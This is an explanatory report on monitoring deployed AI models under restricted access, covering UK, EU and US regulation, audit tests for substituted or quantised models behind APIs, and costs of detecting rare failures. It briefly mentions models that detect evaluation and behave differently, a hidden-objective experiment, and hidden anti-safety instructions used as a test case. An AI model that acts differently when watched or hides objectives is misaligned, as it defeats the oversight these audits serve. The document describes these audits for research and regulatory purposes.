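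The UK equivalent is the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. A supervisory statement sets out the regulator's expectations and is not a rule, but SS1/23, unlike the American guidance, contains no assurance that banks can depart from it without criticism.

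Medical and banking regulation differ partly in timing. A medical regulator can stop a planned change before it reaches patients, while a bank supervisor often learns of a problem only after the bank has used the model. The banking approach makes frequent updates easier, but it relies more on the bank's own staff to notice when a model's performance gradually declines and to be independent enough to object.

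### Developer and health service in the UK

In Great Britain, the developer of a medical device has the legal duty to keep it safe after release, and since June 2025 more detailed regulations have set out how manufacturers must run post-market surveillance. The health service also has duties, which the medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains in *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, last reviewed in September 2024.

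| Task | Developer | Health service organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance after release | Legally responsible | Helps the developer carry it out |
| Updates | Proposes and makes them | Assesses their effect locally, with the developer |
| Safety concerns | Must report and address device failures | Reports them internally, to the developer and to the regulator's Yellow Card system |
| Products the developer no longer supports | – | Needs to monitor and manage them carefully |

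The MHRA says that in England and Wales, a clinical safety standard called DCB0160 legally requires the organisation using a model to monitor the effects of changes. A hospital therefore cannot install a new version of the ward model just because the developer has tested it. It has to consider how the update will affect its own patients and alerts, which makes sense given how much the right threshold differed between the four American health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model.

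The MHRA also warns organisations not to assume that the developer will bear all the liability if a patient is harmed, because it remains unsettled who is liable. An organisation whose model becomes biased as its performance drifts could face legal action under the Equality Act 2010. These risks give hospitals a reason to monitor even where the developer has the main legal duty, but a small hospital may lack the labelled cases or statisticians to do it well.

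## Monitoring with restricted access

Monitoring a model requires some access to the model, its data or its outcomes, and the kind of access determines which methods a monitor can use.

### Levels of access

| Access | Questions it can answer | Methods it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer measured, for which version and which patients | Any independent test |
| Queries | Whether answers to chosen inputs have changed, and how often they are wrong on the monitor's own labelled cases | Drift tests on real inputs, alert rates, error tracking in real use |
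| Outputs with probabilities | Also whether the model is calibrated on those cases | The same methods as for queries |
| Logs and outcomes | Whether inputs, alerts and errors in real use have changed | Tests on the model's internal representations, and running an old version on new cases |
| Parameters | Whether two versions differ, and how each performs on the same cases | Drift tests and error tracking in real use, unless the monitor also has logs and outcomes |
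| Training data and update history | What changed between versions, and whether the training data included patients like the current ones | The same methods as for parameters |

These kinds of access cannot be ranked from least to most. A hospital has logs and outcomes but not the model's parameters, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its parameters but cannot see how other people use it. Some methods also require control over how the model is used. For example, only the hospital can withhold alerts at random, no matter how much an auditor can read.

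Monitors who can see a model's predicted probabilities can detect changes that don't show up in its final outputs. Suppose a ward model sends an alert at a predicted risk of 25%, and an update raises one test patient's predicted risk from 14% to 24%. A monitor who sees only the alerts would miss this change because both values are below the threshold.

Access to training data can matter as much as access to parameters. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites an experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

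A model's update history can show auditors where to look for problems. For example, family doctors in Scotland could already see version 3 of the SPARRA score, which predicts emergency admissions, when researchers were building version 4. The doctors may have given extra care to patients with high scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, warn that version 4 could therefore underestimate those patients' risk. An auditor who didn't know about version 3 would have no reason to suspect this. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, although this slightly reduces accuracy.

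### Detecting a changed model from its answers

An outsider with query-only access can send the same prompts every month and compare the answers. If the model's answers involve no randomness, a single different answer proves that something in the system has changed. Identical answers don't rule out a change. If an update affects 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen prompts have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance.

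Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the outsider has to sample each prompt repeatedly. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60 times out of 100 in January and 45 out of 100 in March. If the model had not changed, a difference that large would occur about 3% of the time. Tracking many such questions adds false alarms, just as testing many inputs does.

An outsider can detect that a model has changed by comparing its answers with earlier ones. To check whether it was the advertised model in the first place, they need a reference, which is a copy they know to be genuine. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a seller can save money by secretly using a cheaper model or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

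### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a seller's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the seller once and runs it 100 times on the genuine copy.

The test then scores every answer. At each point in the text, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer in which every token ranks first scores 0. If the seller's answer scores higher than 97 of the 100 reference answers to the same prompt, its position is 0.97.

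If the two models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten of the 100 prompts in each tenth of the range. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, checks whether the spread is too uneven to be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues simulated sellers who sent a share of their queries, from none to all, to an altered model. The table shows the chance of detection, averaged over those shares, for the rank test and an earlier test that applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the text.

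| Altered model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantised copy | 39–64% | 21–63% |
| 8-bit quantised copy | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 5%, so both tests did little better than chance on some of the 8-bit copies. Those copies may behave almost exactly like the original, but they could still differ on rare inputs.

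In tests of real sellers, the rank test raised an alarm for a small Llama model in 96% of trials at one company and 99% at another, compared with 9% for a genuine copy on a different type of processor. This does not prove that either company was cheating, since unusual settings could have the same effect. In another case, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial because the seller's software left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%.

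### API-TAIL and honest variation

Honest sellers of the same model may add their own instructions, discourage repetition or change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates such differences. It relies on the idea that a seller's settings shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution makes a few answers stand out.

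The auditor sends 200 prompts, once each, and uses a genuine copy to measure how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t)/√(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, minus the logarithm of its probability. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprisal the genuine model would produce at that point. A typical answer has a z near 0.

API-TAIL then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the seller's settings. It counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They chose a limit that each configuration would exceed no more than 5% of the time, which came to between five and eight answers out of 200.

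If a seller replaces 10% of answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute. With a limit of five, at least six answers must stand out for detection, so the chance of detection depends on how much the substitute differs from the original model. The table shows the chance of detecting 10% substitution for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
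| Previous release, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Model from another developer (DeepSeek) | 100% | 100% |

The chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the figures in the first row to 62% and 93%, but did not help with long answers from the developer's own service, where the test almost never detected the older release. An auditor therefore cannot treat a pass as proof that the seller is using the advertised model.

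Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 real, apparently honest endpoints, each a separate service offering either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it with ordinary settings. No endpoint set off an alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. At that rate, monthly audits would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, but the rate was far lower for most endpoints.

These results depend on how "honest" is defined. With repetition penalties left out of the legitimate configurations, the developer's own service set off alarms in 27% of audits with short answers. A service that openly adds its own instructions set off alarms in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That service may well be using the right model, though its customers may not be getting the behaviour they expect.

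The detection results are less realistic than the false-alarm results because the researchers simulated a cheating seller by mixing real answers from substitutes with answers they had generated from the genuine model. With the same set of legitimate configurations, the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions, but Mei and colleagues had adapted it for the comparison.

Both tests need the genuine model's parameters to score the answers, so an outsider cannot use them on a closed chatbot or a commercial sepsis model. The outsider could instead save answers now and compare them with later ones using the MMD test, which needs only text. This might help a medical device maker notice an unannounced change to another company's model, a problem the FDA has raised. The maker would also need cases with known answers to tell whether the change had made the model worse.

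### The cost of finding rare failures

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and an auditor wants to know whether an update has raised the rate to 1 in 500. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of queries in each period has to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The result is about 23,500 queries before the update and 23,500 after it. The auditor would expect to find about 24 failures in the first period and 47 in the second.

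| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Queries in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 235,000 |

Mei and colleagues paid at most 16 cents for 200 requests, and at that price the 47,000 queries would cost less than $40. Checking the answers would cost far more, because a clinician spending one minute on each would need nearly 20 weeks of full-time work. A second model could check them instead, but if it recognised only half of the dangerous answers, the auditor would need about twice as many queries.

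Some designs need fewer queries. An auditor who only wants to know whether the failure rate exceeds a fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 10,000 queries to detect a rate of 1 in 500. Using the same prompts before and after the update could reduce the number to about 7,900, if the model answers each prompt consistently and the update fixes none of the old failures. If the auditor sends 3,000 queries and finds no failures, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

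A company that handles a million queries a day collects 23,500 in 34 minutes. Its logs would contain enough cases to study even very rare failures, but someone would still have to find those cases.

### Test queries and real use

An auditor's queries may differ from those of ordinary users. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 2% of simple questions and 20% of complex ones. If half of the auditor's questions are complex, the measured error rate is 11%. If only 5% of users' questions are complex, the error rate for users is 2.9%. The auditor could reweight the results, but only after learning from logs or a survey what users ask.

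The problem is more serious if the provider can recognise the tests. Repeated prompts, unusual wording or a known account could identify the auditor. Zhu and colleagues point out that a dishonest seller could then send test queries to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheap one. The seller would pass the audit however many queries the auditor sent.

Their test makes its queries harder to recognize by using ordinary prompts from real conversations and sending each one only once. An auditor could also spread the queries over several customers' accounts. But Zhu and colleagues have not tried their method against a seller who knows how it works. Such a seller could use the substitute only for prompts where its answers are unlikely to look unusual.

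This problem can arise even when a provider doesn't intend to cheat. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in real use. More realistic tests reduce that risk. Sampling real conversations avoids it but exposes what users wrote.

### Reasons for restricting access

Rao and colleagues' report (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) collects many practical objections to open access. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Developers want to protect trade secrets, and disclosing their training data could expose them to lawsuits. Some systems run on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so a remote auditor cannot query them.

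The report also describes unintended gaps. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and a customer may not know what an outside application does with its data. Employers can lose track of AI use when staff switch to personal accounts. After releasing an open-weight model, a developer cannot recall the copies or easily see what people do with them.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gathered this material from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into themes. The two smaller workshops were by invitation, and the literature search began with papers that the centre's experts had suggested. Staff did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report gives the number of participants as more than 250, but the attendance figures for the three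 workshops add up to 216.

This method is good for finding out what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show how common or harmful each problem is. The report also concentrates on generative AI, so some of its concerns may not apply to a hospital's risk score.

### A model that could not leave its data

Liley and colleagues developed version 4 of SPARRA using the records of about 4.8 million people in a "data safe haven", a secure computing environment without internet access. They could take out their code and summary results, such as the AUROC, after an independent team had checked them for sensitive information, but not the trained model, because it might have revealed details about individual patients.

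They therefore had to rebuild the model in a different secure environment before Public Health Scotland could use it. They first rewrote the steps that turn raw records into model inputs, and checked that every input matched the original exactly. Then they retrained the model. The retrained model could not match the original exactly, because the computers, software versions and training-validation split were different. They compared its AUROC and calibration with the original's.

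Those comparisons are useful, but only running both models on the same people would show whether some patients' scores had changed substantially. The published evaluation therefore describes a model closely related to the one for use in Scotland. An outsider can inspect the public code but cannot reproduce the scores without the patient records.

Privacy rules also kept the developers from seeing where patients lived, so they could not check whether the model worked equally well in rural and urban areas. If accuracy fell in remote areas, monitoring with the same data would not show it.

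### Monitoring across hospitals without pooling records

Hospitals can sometimes monitor a model together without sharing patient records. In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its own data and shares only summaries. If one hospital finds 30 errors in 400 cases and another finds 20 in 100, adding the counts gives the correct overall error rate of 10%, whereas averaging the two rates would give 13.75%.

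Sharing counts would help small providers most. The small clinic in the earlier Hoeffding example needed 11 years to collect enough labels, but it would need less than 12 weeks if it pooled counts with 49 similar clinics. The clinics would all have to use the same model version and the same definition of an error. They would also have to be careful with small groups, because a count of one might identify a patient.

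*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested this approach at two NHS trusts in the UK. Monitoring software inside each trust ran two commercial AI products on old chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. The software tracked unusual images, changes in the products' findings, and how often staff agreed with the findings. A central dashboard showed summaries about 20 seconds after each image arrived.

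At the first trust, the software flagged 78 images as unusual, most of them because of real problems such as poor positioning. The count mostly reflects the threshold, which the researchers had set so that slightly under 10% of images would exceed it. Most of the AI findings remained stable. The four that appeared to drift may have done so by chance, since the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

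Staff agreement stayed about the same at the first trust. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The staff may have learned when to trust the products, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no independent record of the correct findings. Only four people at each trust took part.

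The study's platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers did not extract the second trust's data in time, so they could analyse images and AI findings at only one of the two trusts. Short retention protects privacy, but it prevents anyone from investigating a problem discovered later. Hospitals could keep the monitoring results longer than the images, though they would have to decide in advance which results an investigator might need.

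FAMOS shows that the software can work inside two hospital networks. The study was a simulation with old images, so it does not show that the system would detect a dangerous fault in daily use. Some of its authors work for the company that makes the platform.

### Legal powers to inspect

The EU AI Act lets authorities demand access that a company would otherwise refuse. For high-risk systems, *Article 74* (European Commission) gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as they need it for their work. The access can be remote. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

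Access to source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, it must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and it must have either exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. It must keep what it learns confidential. Article 74 does not specifically mention model parameters or logs from real use, but the authorities have general powers under other EU law.

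These powers will matter more once companies have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements, as the Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

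Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model if the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate serious risks across the EU.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to turn off logging that would track the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.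 The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office also supervises some finished products. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, it has sole responsibility for certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems.

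None of these provisions gives a hospital or an independent researcher a right to inspect a model. A hospital that wants to see parameters, test data or a record of updates has to negotiate for them when it buys the product. The provisions also suit investigations better than routine monitoring, because an authority has to justify its requests.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Two AI companies have voluntarily given outsiders deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that supervisors station inside banks. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

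OpenAI announced similar agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within a scope agreed with the company. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with this much access could examine evidence that no set of queries would reveal, such as internal test results or the reasons for an update. But their access comes from an agreement with the company they are assessing, whereas a bank examiner's comes from the law. Redacting a security flaw from a published report protects users, but redacting the size of a test or the failure rate could leave readers unable to judge the conclusion. Delaying publication may be harmless for a yearly report, but a warning about a model that changes every few weeks could arrive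 after the company has replaced that model.

Working inside a company could also make it harder to evaluate that company for the public. When the European Commission appoints an independent expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule does not automatically exclude embedded assessors, but those who know a company's models best may have the most trouble showing they are independent of it.

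### How much access to give

The main argument for deeper access is that outsiders cannot answer some of the most important questions by querying a model. Queries do not show how often the model fails in real use, and a provider who recognises them can make the results worthless. Parameters, training data and update history can also help outsiders explain failures they could otherwise only observe.

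Each additional person with a copy of a model's parameters or of patient records adds a risk of theft or a privacy breach. Inspections also take expert time, which small developers would find hardest to spare. More access may do little good if the inspector lacks the skill to use it or cannot publish the result.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a ward model still works needs recent inputs, scores, treatments and outcomes, but source code would add little. The auditor could do much of this work inside the hospital's own network. An auditor investigating why an update made the model worse for one group of patients would probably need both versions of the model and some of the training data.

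The provider of a closed system could make outside checks easier by depositing a copy of each version with a trusted third party. Auditors could send the third party the answers that customers receive, and it could score them with a test such as API-TAIL without showing the auditors the parameters. The provider would have to pay for secure storage and computing, and trust the third party to prevent leaks. The check could provide evidence about whether customers are getting the same version that the regulator or the embedded assessors examined, though it could not show that the model is safe. An inspection inside the company cannot by itself show which version customers are getting.
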